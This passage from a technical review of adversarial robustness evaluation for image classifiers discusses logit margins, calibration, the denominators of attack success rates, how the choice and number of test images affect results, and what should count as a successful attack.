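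A large share of margins near zero is therefore a reason to distrust a good result under a single attack, but it doesn't prove that the network is weak. Seguin and colleagues' robust networks also had many margins near zero, and the scale of the logits differs between networks. Kanai and colleagues accounted for scale by comparing each margin with the gradients of the logits. Networks with many small margins by this measure also had low accuracy under AutoAttack.

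Large margins are even weaker evidence. The one-vs-the-rest loss in the last row penalises every wrong logit separately instead of only comparing it with the correct one. For the cat picture, this loss is 3.46, while cross-entropy is 0.17, so training keeps pushing the logits apart. Kanai and colleagues applied the one-vs-the-rest loss to the 40% of pictures with the smallest margins in each training batch. Applying it to more pictures further increased the margins on the training set, but robust accuracy on the test set fell.

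### Confident when right or confident when wrong

Ordinary and robust networks differ more clearly when confidence is measured separately for right and wrong answers. In *MixedNUTS*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared the confidence margins of two CIFAR-100 networks. The ordinary one, with 91.4% clean accuracy, was more confident in its wrong answers under attack than in its right answers on clean pictures. The robust one, with 75.2% clean accuracy, was more confident when right, and even its correct answers under attack generally had larger margins than its mistakes on clean pictures. They also found larger median margins for correct answers in a range of other robust networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) had reported a similar reversal for ordinary networks under PGD.

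Part of the ordinary network's confidence in its errors comes from the attack. Bai and colleagues modified AutoAttack to keep the perturbation that did the most damage to the margin, so the search continued after the label had changed. A minimum-norm attack, which stops just past the boundary, would have produced errors with almost no margin on the same network. But the robust network faced the same modified attack, and its errors still had small margins.

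Bai and colleagues used this difference to combine the two networks. The combination uses the ordinary network's prediction unless the robust network predicts a different class with a large enough confidence margin. If the robust network's output has a weight of 75% in the mixture, for example, a margin above one third is always enough. They also widened the difference between the robust network's confident and unconfident predictions. The resulting combination had 83.1% accuracy on clean inputs and 41.8% under an adapted version of AutoAttack, compared with 75.2% and 42.7% for the robust network alone.

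A network can still make many confident errors even when the medians differ. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, tested how well robust CIFAR-10 networks rank their answers by confidence under AutoAttack. When limited to their most confident answers, with at most 5% of those answers wrong, networks from three strong training methods could answer only 18% to 26% of the attacked pictures. The network that could answer 23% classified 55% of all attacked pictures correctly, so a perfect ranking would have let it answer almost 60%.

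Higher robust accuracy didn't reliably come with better ranking. Sournac and colleagues measured ranking with a score that rises with the number of errors and the network's confidence in them. One newer method was more accurate than plain adversarial training, averaged over clean and attacked images (69.9% against 68.1%), but had a slightly worse score (8.00 against 7.85). Their own method, which also trains the network to keep its certainty stable under attack, scored 6.52, compared with 7.68 for the best of six existing methods, and also raised accuracy.

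### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups pictures by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Suppose 60 pictures have 90% confidence and 80% accuracy, and 40 have 60% confidence and 70% accuracy. Both gaps are 10 points, so the error is 10 points. If overconfidence counts as positive and underconfidence as negative, the result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points. This signed error equals average confidence minus accuracy, here 78% − 76%.

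Studies disagree about whether adversarial training makes classifiers underconfident or overconfident on clean images. Croce and colleagues found that most of the ℓ∞ networks they examined on RobustBench were significantly underconfident, and *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) reports the same tendency. But in *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) found that their PGD-trained ResNet-18 was more overconfident than an ordinary network. Their CIFAR-10 results are below, with average confidence calculated from the signed error. The attack is AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

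| Training | Clean accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.0% | 97.7% | 4.7 | 0.3% |
| Focal loss | 93.1% | 94.7% | 1.7 | 0.1% |
| PGD | 87.0% | 94.6% | 7.7 | 61.9% |
| Fixed limit, L = 1 | 63.1% | 40.1% | 23.0 | 47.5% |
| LiST | 86.6% | 86.4% | 0.8 | 43.3% |

PGD training lowered average confidence by three points but accuracy by six, so the network was more overconfident than an ordinary one even though it was less confident.

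Overfitting may explain why the studies disagree. During adversarial training, a network learns from attacked pictures, which it often misclassifies, so it should be underconfident on clean pictures, which are easier. If training continues until the network fits nearly all the attacked training pictures, its confidence rises, but its accuracy on test pictures doesn't rise as much. Seguin and colleagues saw large logits on training pictures late in training, which is consistent with this explanation, but none of these studies tested it.

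Calibration and average confidence are also poor guides to robustness in the table. Focal loss, which reduces overconfidence in ordinary training, gave the second-best calibration but the lowest accuracy under attack. The network with its Lipschitz constant L limited to 1 had an average confidence of only 40% but withstood the attack on almost half of the pictures.

An evaluator can improve calibration after training by dividing all the logits by one number, the temperature. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and a temperature below 1 raises it, but neither makes the network more robust. Croce and colleagues found that this rescaling narrowed the calibration gap between robust and ordinary networks but did not close it.

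LiST adjusts the limit L during training instead. After each pass through the data, it calculates the temperature that would calibrate the network best and divides L by it. The limit therefore tightens when the network is overconfident, which also affects robustness. With an extra loss term that encourages larger margins, accuracy under attack rose from 43.3% to 53.0% and the calibration error stayed low, at 1.2, but clean accuracy fell to 76.9%.

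### Attacks on confidence alone

An attacker can also change a classifier's confidence without changing the label it predicts. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) shows a picture of a Samoyed dog that a network labels correctly with 40.1% confidence. After the attack, the label is still correct but the confidence is 2.3%, which can be the highest value only if there are at least 44 labels. This would count as a failed attack under the usual attack success rate, even though a system that acts only on confident answers would now ignore the picture.

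Attackers can also raise a classifier's confidence. According to *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, adversarially trained networks have some natural protection against this because they are underconfident.

*CalCErt* (2026) gives calibration guarantees for medical image classifiers, where a doctor's next step may depend on the confidence as well as the label. It measures calibration on clean images and allows for sampling error. It then uses a limit on how fast the confidence can change as the image changes to calculate the worst calibration error that any ℓ2 perturbation within the budget could cause in each confidence group. It works on existing networks without retraining.

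## How much does the choice of test images matter?

In the ten-image example from the first section, the attack at a budget of 8/255 succeeded on five of the eight correctly classified images, a success rate of 62.5%. Dividing by all ten images instead gives 50%, and also counting the two original errors as successes gives 70%.

The choice matters most when classifiers differ in clean accuracy. Here are three invented classifiers, each tested on 100 images:

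| Classifier | Right before the attack | Broken | Broken, out of those right | Broken, out of all | All errors, out of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 36 | 40% | 36% | 46% |
| B | 60 | 27 | 45% | 27% | 67% |
| C | 50 | 15 | 30% | 15% | 65% |

The ranking of the classifiers is different in each of the last three columns. Dividing the number of broken images by the number of all images makes A look worst, because A classified the most images correctly before the attack and only those images can be broken. By this measure, a classifier that got every image wrong before the attack would score 0%, the best possible result.

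Counting all errors ranks A first, which is right in that A still classifies 54 images correctly under attack, against 35 for C and 33 for B. The resulting error rate is 100% minus robust accuracy. But it is a poor measure of the attack, since an attack that changed nothing would "succeed" on half of C's images. *SoK* (2024) warns that such a rate rewards attacks on models that already perform badly. The paper proposes a score that uses the result on unaltered images as a baseline and is negative if the attack does worse than that baseline.

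Dividing the number of successful attacks by the number of correctly classified images separates the effect of the attack from the classifier's own mistakes. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) uses this denominator for that reason, and also reports accuracy under attack over all images. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, uses the same denominator. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) adds that a defence may lower clean accuracy, and that evaluators shouldn't count those errors as attack successes.

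A success rate with this denominator doesn't reflect accuracy lost on clean images, though, as with the two RobustBench networks in the first section. Kotyan and Vargas tested a defence named total variance minimisation, which alters each picture before classification. When the attacker could change every pixel value by up to 3/255, the success rate was 4%, compared with 12% for an adversarially trained network. But the defence had a clean accuracy of only 47.55%, against 87.11% for adversarial training. These figures imply robust accuracies of about 46% for total variance minimisation and 77% for adversarial training.

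### Fragile images

The images used to compute a success rate also differ in how easy they are to attack. Attacking large images takes a lot of computation, so most ImageNet studies use a subset, most often 1,000 images. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, examined how the choice of subset affects the results. They took seven networks, ranging from AlexNet to two vision transformers (ViT-B and ViT-L), and kept the 19,025 validation images that all seven classified correctly.

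They then measured transfer, or whether an adversarial example made on one network also misled another. Seven networks give 42 ordered pairs. They used PGD, a version of PGD with momentum, and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for small ℓ2 perturbations. Averaged over the three attacks, 585 images transferred in fewer than 5 of the 42 pairs, and 1,743 transferred in more than 25.

Ozbulak and colleagues changed at least one network's prediction on 9,615 images, about half of the total, without an adversarial attack. They added uniform or Gaussian noise, or brightened or darkened every pixel equally. They called these images fragile, and PGD examples made from them transferred much more often than those made from the other half. The share of fragile images would be smaller in a milder test, because an image counted as fragile if just one of seven networks changed its prediction, and the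 size limit was 38/255, more than nine times RobustBench's ImageNet limit.

The network's output on the unaltered image predicts part of this. Ozbulak and colleagues divided the second-highest confidence by the highest. For the cat picture from the first section, the ratio is 11.4/84.4, or 0.135. Because the confidences come from a softmax, the ratio equals e^(−logit margin), here e^(−2), so for any one network, sorting images by the ratio reverses their order by logit margin. With PGD, the ratio correlated at 0.58 with the number of successful transfers and at −0.64 with the size of the ℓ2 perturbation needed.

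### What a 12.5-point range means

Ozbulak and colleagues next drew 1,000 of the 19,025 images at random, calculated the transfer rate for a pair of networks, and repeated this 10,000 times. They report a difference of up to 12.5 points between the lowest and the highest draw, and conclude that even random sampling can produce conflicting results. (The widest range in their detailed results is slightly larger, 13.6 points for PGD examples made on AlexNet and tested on SqueezeNet.)

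Chance alone predicts a range of about this size. If a share p of all images transfers, the rate in a random draw of n images has a standard deviation of

√( p × (1 − p) / n )

For p = 0.5 and n = 1,000, the standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points. In 10,000 draws, the lowest and highest values typically lie about 3.85 standard deviations below and above the average, so the expected range is 2 × 3.85 × 1.6, or roughly 12 points.

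The 12.5 points are the difference between the highest and lowest rates among 10,000 evaluators. Two evaluators who each drew 1,000 images at random would get rates more than 4.4 points apart only about 5% of the time.

Some of the published ranges don't fit this calculation. For Carlini-Wagner examples made on ViT-L and tested on AlexNet, the average rate is 12.5% and the range is 12.1 points, compared with a predicted range of about 8. For the momentum attack from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the range is 8.1 points, compared with a predicted 11. Simple random draws shouldn't differ this much from the predictions, so these ranges may contain errors or reflect a detail of the procedure that the paper doesn't describe.

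The same doubt applies to the paper's proposed remedy. Ozbulak and colleagues removed the images with the highest and lowest confidence ratios and found that the range shrank from 12.5 to 7.6 points. Both figures match the results for PGD examples transferred from ViT-B to ViT-L, where the average rate fell from 44.7% to 42.0%. But each image either transfers or doesn't, so how much the rate varies between random draws depends almost entirely on the average rate and the number of images. Neither changed much, and the predicted range is still more than 11 points after filtering. Filtering also means the result no longer describes the whole dataset.

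Choosing images non-randomly is a much greater danger than an unlucky draw. Ozbulak and colleagues also drew images only from the tenth with the lowest confidence ratios, where the network strongly prefers one label, and only from the tenth with the highest. These are average transfer rates for PGD:

| Prepared on → tested on | All images | Lowest tenth | Highest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L → AlexNet | 34.2% | 1.7% | 88.2% |
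| AlexNet → SqueezeNet | 47.8% | 5.6% | 94.0% |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 29.4% | 7.4% | 69.2% |
| ViT-L → ViT-B | 67.2% | 52.6% | 86.0% |

An evaluator could end up near the lowest tenth without meaning to, for example by attacking only images that the network classifies with very high confidence in order to exclude ambiguous ones. Attacking more images of this kind would make the figure more precise without correcting the bias.

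### How many images are enough?

A 95% confidence interval is a range around the measured rate. In about 95% of random draws, it contains the rate that the evaluator would find with unlimited images of the same kind. The usual approximation is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations:

| Images attacked | Interval at a rate of 50% | Interval at a rate of 10% or 90% |
|---|---|---|
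| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±5.9 points |
| 500 | ±4.4 points | ±2.6 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±1.9 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point | ±0.6 points |

Halving the width of a confidence interval takes four times as many images. The attack success rate includes only images that the network classified correctly before the attack. If a network with 60% clean accuracy is tested on 1,000 images, its attack success rate is based on 600 of them, and a rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of ±4.0 points.

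The approximation is inaccurate near 0% and 100%. If an attack fails on all 1,000 images, the formula gives an interval of zero width, but a true success rate of up to about 0.3% is still plausible.

*A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) uses a more cautious calculation, Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for every sample size and every rate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is no larger than

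√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

The thesis uses 5,000 random training images, instead of the full set of about 60,000, to estimate errors under attack. For δ = 0.01, the formula gives a margin of error of 2.3 points. The approximation above gives 1.8 points at the same confidence level, so the stronger guarantee widens the margin by only 0.5 points.

Subsets of about 1,000 images remain common. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, runs AutoAttack on 1,024 validation images, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±3.1 percentage points at a rate of 50%. If two networks differ by one point on such a test, their separate intervals can't show which is more robust.

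These intervals account only for random variation in which images were sampled. They don't account for a biased selection of images or for harmful perturbations that the attack missed. They also depend on what the evaluator wants to know. Someone who attacks all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images has no sampling error for that test set, so the ±1 point applies only to conclusions about new images of the same kind.

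### Testing two models on the same images

Comparing two models takes far fewer images if both are tested on the same ones. Suppose network A classifies 600 of 1,000 images correctly under attack and network B classifies 630. If each network had its own random sample, the 95% interval for the 3-point difference would be ±4.3 points, so B's lead could easily be due to chance.

Now suppose both networks faced the same 1,000 images and that 580 of these withstood the attack on both. Then 20 images withstood it only on A and 50 only on B. The other 930 images say nothing about which network is better, since the outcome was the same for both. The standard deviation of the difference is

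√( 20 + 50 − (50 − 20)² / 1,000 ) / 1,000

The standard error is 0.83 points, which gives an interval of ±1.6 points around the 3-point difference. If the two networks were equally robust, each of the 70 images would be as likely to favour A as B, and a split at least as uneven as 50 to 20 would occur about once in 2,000 tests. If each network were tested on a separate sample, the evaluator would need almost 7,000 images per network for the same precision.

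Testing two networks on the same images helps because images that are hard for one network are often hard for another. If the two networks failed on unrelated images, using the same sample would make no difference.

A paired comparison needs the result for every image, which a published percentage doesn't provide. Carlini and colleagues recommend per-example reporting, in which the evaluator records for each image whether any of the attacks succeeded, instead of giving one average per attack. Their reason is that defence A may have the better average against one attack and defence B against another, which leaves it unclear which defence is stronger.

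Results from Kotyan and Vargas show that the choice of images can strongly shift the success rates for all networks at once. They attacked seven undefended CIFAR-10 networks by changing one pixel, first on 100 random images and later on a different set. The success rate rose for all seven, including from 12% to 29% for ResNet, from 11% to 20% for WideResNet and from 9% to 20% for DenseNet. Comparing ResNet's 29% on the second set with WideResNet's 11% on the first would greatly exaggerate the difference between the two networks. The ranking was similar on both sets, with WideResNet and DenseNet among the most robust and LeNet by far the least. The attack's search is partly random, which may explain some of the differences, but not why all seven rates rose.

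With only 100 images, small differences between networks mean little. Kotyan and Vargas treated attack success rates within five points of the lowest as equally good. This five-point margin allows for some of the uncertainty but is narrower than the ±9.8 points in the table.

### Images that every model gets right

Robust accuracy is easy to compare between models tested on the same images because it is calculated over all of them. Attack success rates are harder to compare because they are calculated only over the images each model classifies correctly, and these differ between models. Evaluators therefore often keep only the images that all the models classify correctly.

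This filter is justified for transfer because if the second network already misclassified the original picture, its error on the altered version would not show that the attack had transferred. But the filter also makes the test easier. Ozbulak and colleagues kept 19,025 images, about 38% of ImageNet's validation set, and they describe their study as a best-case analysis because it leaves out images that are hard for at least one network.

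The attack success rate for one model then depends on which other models are in the comparison. In the ten-image example, suppose an evaluator compares the classifier with a weaker one that misclassifies the images at distances 1, 2 and 3. Five images remain in the common set, and the attack succeeds on two of them, so the success rate against the first classifier falls from 62.5% to 40%, even though neither the classifier nor the attack has changed. Adding another weak model could shrink the set again. Robust accuracy over all the images avoids this problem, so it is worth reporting alongside any success rate on a common set.

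### Differences between classes

Some classes are easier to attack than others. Across the networks and defences that Kotyan and Vargas tested, attacks on birds and cats succeeded more often than attacks on frogs and trucks. They attribute this to the closer decision boundaries between classes with similar features. A small change can make a network classify a cat as a dog, while few other CIFAR-10 classes look much like a frog.

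The mix of classes in a subset affects the attack success rate. If an attack succeeds on 80% of cats and 40% of trucks, the rate is 60% on an equal mix and 68% on a set with 70% cats and 30% trucks. A random draw roughly preserves the full test set's mix, but taking the first files in a folder may not. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images for each of 1,000 classes, so in a copy sorted by class in the standard order, the first 1,000 images cover only 20 classes, all of them fish and birds.

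Drawing the same number of images from each class keeps the class mix from varying between samples and makes the overall estimate slightly more precise. If half of the classes have a success rate of 80% and the other half 40%, the interval for 1,000 images narrows from ±3.0 to ±2.8 points. Rates for single classes are much less certain. A balanced sample of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images contains 100 per class, so each class has an interval of up to ±9.8 points, and the class that appears most vulnerable may appear so only because of which images were drawn.

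A network is margin-consistent if its logit margins rank images in nearly the same order as their input margins, which are the images' distances to misclassification. The logit margins of such a network can show differences in robustness between classes without an attack on every image. Ngnawé and colleagues compared the two margins class by class on CIFAR-10. In a strongly consistent network, the two were strongly correlated within every class, and classes with small input margins also had small logit margins. In a weakly consistent network, the correlation varied greatly between classes, so the logit margin could make one class look safer than another when it was not.

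### Estimates from a few hundred images

Small random subsets can give useful estimates, and for some defences they are the only practical option. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) presents one such defence, DiffPure, which adds noise to each image and then uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the noise and, ideally, any adversarial perturbation. Each step of an attack on DiffPure usually takes 50 to 150 network evaluations, so Nie and colleagues attacked only 512 randomly chosen test images.

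To check this subset, they used it to run AutoAttack against defended networks that already had results on RobustBench. Of the 25 robust accuracies they compared, 16 differed from the published value by less than 1.5 points, and the largest difference was 3.0 points. This agrees with the theoretical interval of about ±4 points for 512 images at a rate of 60%.

The average difference between scores on the subset and on the full test set was 1.1 points, a little less than the 1.7 or so that chance would typically produce. But the 25 comparisons are not independent, because the networks shared the same images. On CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ attacks, ten of the eleven networks scored higher on the subset, which suggests that it was slightly too easy. A different subset of 512 images could have shifted most of the networks' scores by two or three points.

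Nie and colleagues write that the relative performance of the methods stayed the same. That holds for large differences, but four pairs that were less than one percentage point apart on RobustBench changed places. For example, one network led another by 60.75% to 60.04% on the full test set but trailed it by 61.72% to 62.11% on the subset.

DiffPure's own results need the same caution. With one standard network design, its ℓ∞ robust accuracy was 70.64%, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network without extra data. That is a difference of about 28 images out of 512, which is unlikely to be luck if the two defences fail on mostly the same images. In the ℓ2 norm, the corresponding figures were 78.58% and 78.32%, a difference of one or two images. Nie and colleagues give an uncertainty of ±0.39 points for the 70.64%, but this can't include the choice of images, which was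 fixed. The sampling interval is about ±3.9 points. (Whether the attacks on DiffPure were strong enough is a separate question.)

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* uses a fixed random quarter of the CIFAR test images and reports robust accuracies about 0.5 points above those on RobustBench. The evaluation also leaves out FAB, one of AutoAttack's four attacks, so it's impossible to tell how much of this gap comes from the subset.

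Ngnawé and colleagues use logit margins to get more information out of a small subset. Their method works as follows:

1. Draw a few hundred test images at random and measure their input margins with an attack.
2. Find the logit-margin threshold that best reproduces the robust accuracy on this subset.
3. Calculate the logit margins of all the test images, which takes one pass through the network for each.
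4. Estimate robust accuracy as the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly with a logit margin above the threshold.

The last two steps can correct for an unlucky draw. Suppose a subset of 500 images contains too many hard ones, so that only 280 of them (56%) withstand the attack. The evaluator chooses a threshold so that 56% of the subset is correctly classified with a margin above it. If 60% of the full test set meets the same condition, the estimate rises from 56% to 60%.

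Ngnawé and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using ten random subsets of each size. For most networks, the average error was below two points once the subset had 300 images, and for some it was already small with 100. Simply reporting the robust accuracy of the 300 attacked images would give an average error of about 2.2 points, so an error just under two points would be only a small improvement.

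The method can be more accurate when logit margins are a reliable guide to input margins. With perfect margin consistency, the only uncertainty would be where the threshold lies between two neighbouring images in the subset, ranked by logit margin. For 500 images, that gap contains on average about 0.2% of the test set. The estimates were poor for DI0 and XU80, the two networks whose logit margins correlate only weakly with the input margins. An evaluator who doesn't know whether a network is consistent can first check the correlation on the attacked subset, since Ngnawé and colleagues found that the estimated correlation changed little with the number of images.

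### Averages over successes only

Many papers also report the average perturbation size over successful attacks only. This average covers a different set of images for each attack, network and budget. In the ten-image example, a perfect attack with a budget of 8/255 breaks the images at distances 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7, with an average perturbation of 3.6/255. A weaker attack that breaks only the three nearest images, with the same perturbations, has an average of 2/255 and looks more efficient because it failed on the harder images.

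The results of Ozbulak and colleagues contain a real case. These are Carlini-Wagner examples made on ResNet-50 and tested on DenseNet-121, with images grouped by their confidence ratio:

| Images | Transfer rate | Mean ℓ2 size of successful perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | 1.2% | 3.03 |
| Middle four fifths | 10.5% | 3.18 |
| Highest tenth | 52.7% | 2.32 |

The attack succeeded almost nine times as often on the middle group as on the lowest tenth. The average perturbation was slightly smaller for the lowest tenth, which would make that group seem easier to attack, but this average (3.03) includes only the images on which the attack succeeded, about one in eighty. When the examples were made on ViT-L and tested on AlexNet, the same attack never succeeded on the lowest tenth, so there was no average to report.

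Average confidence also depends on which images are counted. *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (2017) reports the average confidence in the wrong label over successful perturbations only. By this measure, an attack that succeeds on 5 of 100 images with 90% average confidence scores higher than one that succeeds on 80 with 70%.

A median over all attacked images avoids much of the problem. Failures count as distances above the budget, and their exact values don't matter as long as the attack breaks more than half of the images. For the eight correctly classified images, the median is halfway between the fourth and fifth distances, or 6/255, the same as with an unlimited budget. The weaker attack breaks only three of the eight, so its median is known only to be above 8/255. If two attacks both fail on many images, the evaluator can compare their average perturbations on the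 images both broke and report the two success rates separately.

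## What should count as a successful attack?

For most of the success rates so far, an attack succeeds if the classifier labels the original image correctly and then gives the altered version a different label. This rule works well as long as the alteration is too small to affect what the picture shows. It can mislead when the alteration changes what the picture shows, and it doesn't cover classifiers that may decline to answer.

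Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, compare three tests of success from the literature. Let x be the original input and x′ the altered one. Let h stand for the classifier's answer and c for the correct label. The attack succeeds

- by the prediction-change test if h(x′) ≠ h(x);
- by the original-label test if h(x′) ≠ c(x);
- by the true-error test if h(x′) ≠ c(x′).

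A handwritten 4 shows where they disagree:

| Correct label, before → after | Classifier's answer, before → after | Prediction change | Original label | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 → 4 | 4 → 9 | success | success | success |
| 4 → 4 | 9 → 4 | success | failure | failure |
| 4 → 4 | 9 → 9 | failure | success | success |
| 4 → 9 | 4 → 9 | success | success | failure |
| 4 → 9 | 4 → 4 | failure | failure | success |

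The three tests always agree if the classifier labels the original image correctly and the perturbation doesn't change the correct label. An evaluator can guarantee the first condition by attacking only correctly classified images. Whether the second holds depends on the perturbation budget, and a person has to look at the perturbed images to check it.

A figure by Alaifari and colleagues contains a real example of the second row. The network MNIST-B misclassified one of the digits, and ADef, which deforms an image until the predicted label changes, changed the label to the correct one. Under the prediction-change test, the attack succeeded, even though it only corrected an error. The published ADef success rates exclude such cases because they cover only correctly classified images. Inception-v3 misclassifies more than a fifth of unaltered ImageNet images, so applying the prediction-change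 test to every image could add many such corrections to the success count.

The tests can also give different distances from an input to failure. In one task that Diochnos and colleagues study, each input is a string of 100 random bits, and the correct answer is "yes" only if certain bits are all 1. If 20 bits matter, only about one random string in a million has the answer "yes", so a training set of 7,232 strings almost certainly contains none. A standard learning algorithm therefore keeps its starting rule, which answers "yes" only if all 100 bits are 1.

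For a typical string, both the correct answer and the learned answer are "no". Changing the learned answer means turning every 0 into a 1, which takes about 50 changes. Changing the correct answer to "yes" takes only about ten, because only the zeros among the 20 bits that matter have to change, and the learned rule still gives "no". The rule therefore looks about five times as robust by the prediction-change test as by the true-error test.

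By the true-error test, a classifier that is always right has an attack success rate of zero at any budget. But if an alteration actually turns a 4 into a 9, the classifier correctly changes its answer, and the other two tests count this as a successful attack.

### When the picture really changes

On MNIST, the usual ℓ∞ budget is 0.3 for pixel values between 0 and 1, and some defences aim for 0.4. At 0.4, an attacker can raise black pixels to 0.4 and lower white ones to 0.6, which leaves a fifth of the original contrast. They can also redraw parts of the digit by keeping the contrast in some places and removing it in others.

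Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested whether such changes alter what people see. A program moved each of 100 test digits towards the most similar training digit of another class. One researcher also changed 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as label-changing if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

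| Method | Label changed at 0.3 | Label changed at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 21% | 37% |
| By hand | 26% | 88% |

Careless labelling can't explain these results, since all the participants agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered digits.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network with a certified robust accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. The proof is correct, so no allowed change to those 87% of test digits can move the network away from the original label. But on the 50 digits altered by hand, the network agreed with people only 12% of the time. It kept giving the old label to pictures that now showed a different digit, as in the last row of the first table. Under the usual original-label test, a classifier that agreed with people on every picture would have a robust accuracy of at most 12% on these 50 digits and would rank far below the certified network.

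Tramèr and colleagues call such pictures invariance-based adversarial examples, because the classifier's answer stays the same when it should change. Adversarial training made networks more prone to this error. On the digits whose label the program had changed at a budget of 0.3, a network trained with PGD at that budget never agreed with people, while an undefended network agreed with them on a third. There were only about 20 such digits, but a series of networks trained at increasing budgets showed the same trend, and even those trained below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one.

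A network can learn this excessive robustness because MNIST contains no pictures that would expose it. Risse and colleagues found that digits with different labels are at least 0.88 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. With a budget of 0.4, the allowed changes around one digit therefore never overlap with those around a digit with a different label, and a network can fit all the labels perfectly. The redrawn digits lie in the gaps between the original digits. The network can also rely on clues that happen to work in this dataset. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST and withstands noise of size 0.4, but people don't recognise an 8 by counting bright pixels.

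A smaller budget reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because ℓp norms don't measure what a picture shows. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 norm of 19. Random noise with the same norm is barely visible. A classifier that is robust to every change of this size will therefore miss the pineapple.

A better measure of distance is also hard to find. An ideal one would always place a picture closer to pictures with the same label than to those with a different label. Given such a measure and one labelled example of each class, a program could classify any picture perfectly by finding the nearest example. Building the measure is therefore at least as hard as classification. For borderline pictures, evaluators have to ask people, as *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019)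 recommended.

### Attacked photographs that people also misread

Label-changing images can also make a network look less robust than it is. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found such images in the test results of their own network, which leads RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list. The network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Three team members and GPT-4 then labelled the misclassified images.

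An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one of the three people did so with high confidence. The remaining 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class, and most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. The others no longer showed any class clearly.

The original-label test counts all 727 as failures of the network. Leaving them out raises robust accuracy from 7,371/10,000, or 73.7%, to 7,371/9,273, or 79.5%. The attack success rate falls from 21.3% to somewhere between 14.7% and 20.5%. (The exact figure depends on how many of the invalid images the network had already misclassified before the attack.)

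The corrected accuracy is probably too high, because Bartoldson and colleagues checked only the images that the network got wrong, and removing images from this group can only raise the score. If people also misread some of the 7,371 images that the network labelled "correctly" under attack, the network made the same kind of error on them as the certified MNIST network did. A fair correction would have more than three people, none of them from the team that built the network, label a random sample of all the attacked images.

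Even so, the study gives a good reason not to expect 100% on this benchmark. On average, the three people labelled about 64% of the 2,629 images correctly. If they had labelled all the other images correctly, their accuracy over the whole test set would be about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolated from many networks of different sizes and found that robust accuracy also levels off near 90%, however much computation goes into training. The agreement may be partly a coincidence, since the two estimates rest on very different assumptions.

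The invalid images suggest that the correct label of a CIFAR-10 picture can change at 8/255, far below the 34/255 at which the closest pair of pictures makes errors unavoidable. Such images are more of a problem for robust networks, because fooling them often requires altering features that people use too, while an undefended network can be fooled by changes that people can't see. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier research in which images made by attacking robust networks misled people more easily. As networks improve, invalid images will probably make up a growing share of the remaining failures.

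### Any wrong label, or a particular one

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs one that the attacker has chosen in advance. The targeted success rate can be much lower, because some classes resemble each other much more than others. Alaifari and colleagues used ADef to deform a single handwritten 9 into each of the other nine digits. These are the largest displacements it needed, in pixels:

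| Target | 4 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 0.57 | 1.15 | 1.34 | 1.39 | 1.43 | 2.22 | 2.30 | 2.37 | 2.53 |

With a limit of 1 pixel, an untargeted attack on this digit succeeds, but only one of the nine targeted attacks does. With a limit of 2 pixels, five of the nine succeed, and with the usual 3 pixels all of them do. A targeted success rate therefore means little unless the evaluator reports how they chose the targets. The ImageNet examples from Alaifari and colleagues target the label with the second-highest, the 50th-highest or the lowest probability, and these are not equally hard to reach.

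Untargeted attack success rates on ImageNet include many confusions between similar classes, such as ptarmigan and partridge. Whether these should count depends on how the classifier will be used. They matter in an app for birdwatchers, but a self-driving car only needs to detect that there is a bird on the road. For the car, an evaluator could group similar labels and count only changes from one group to another.

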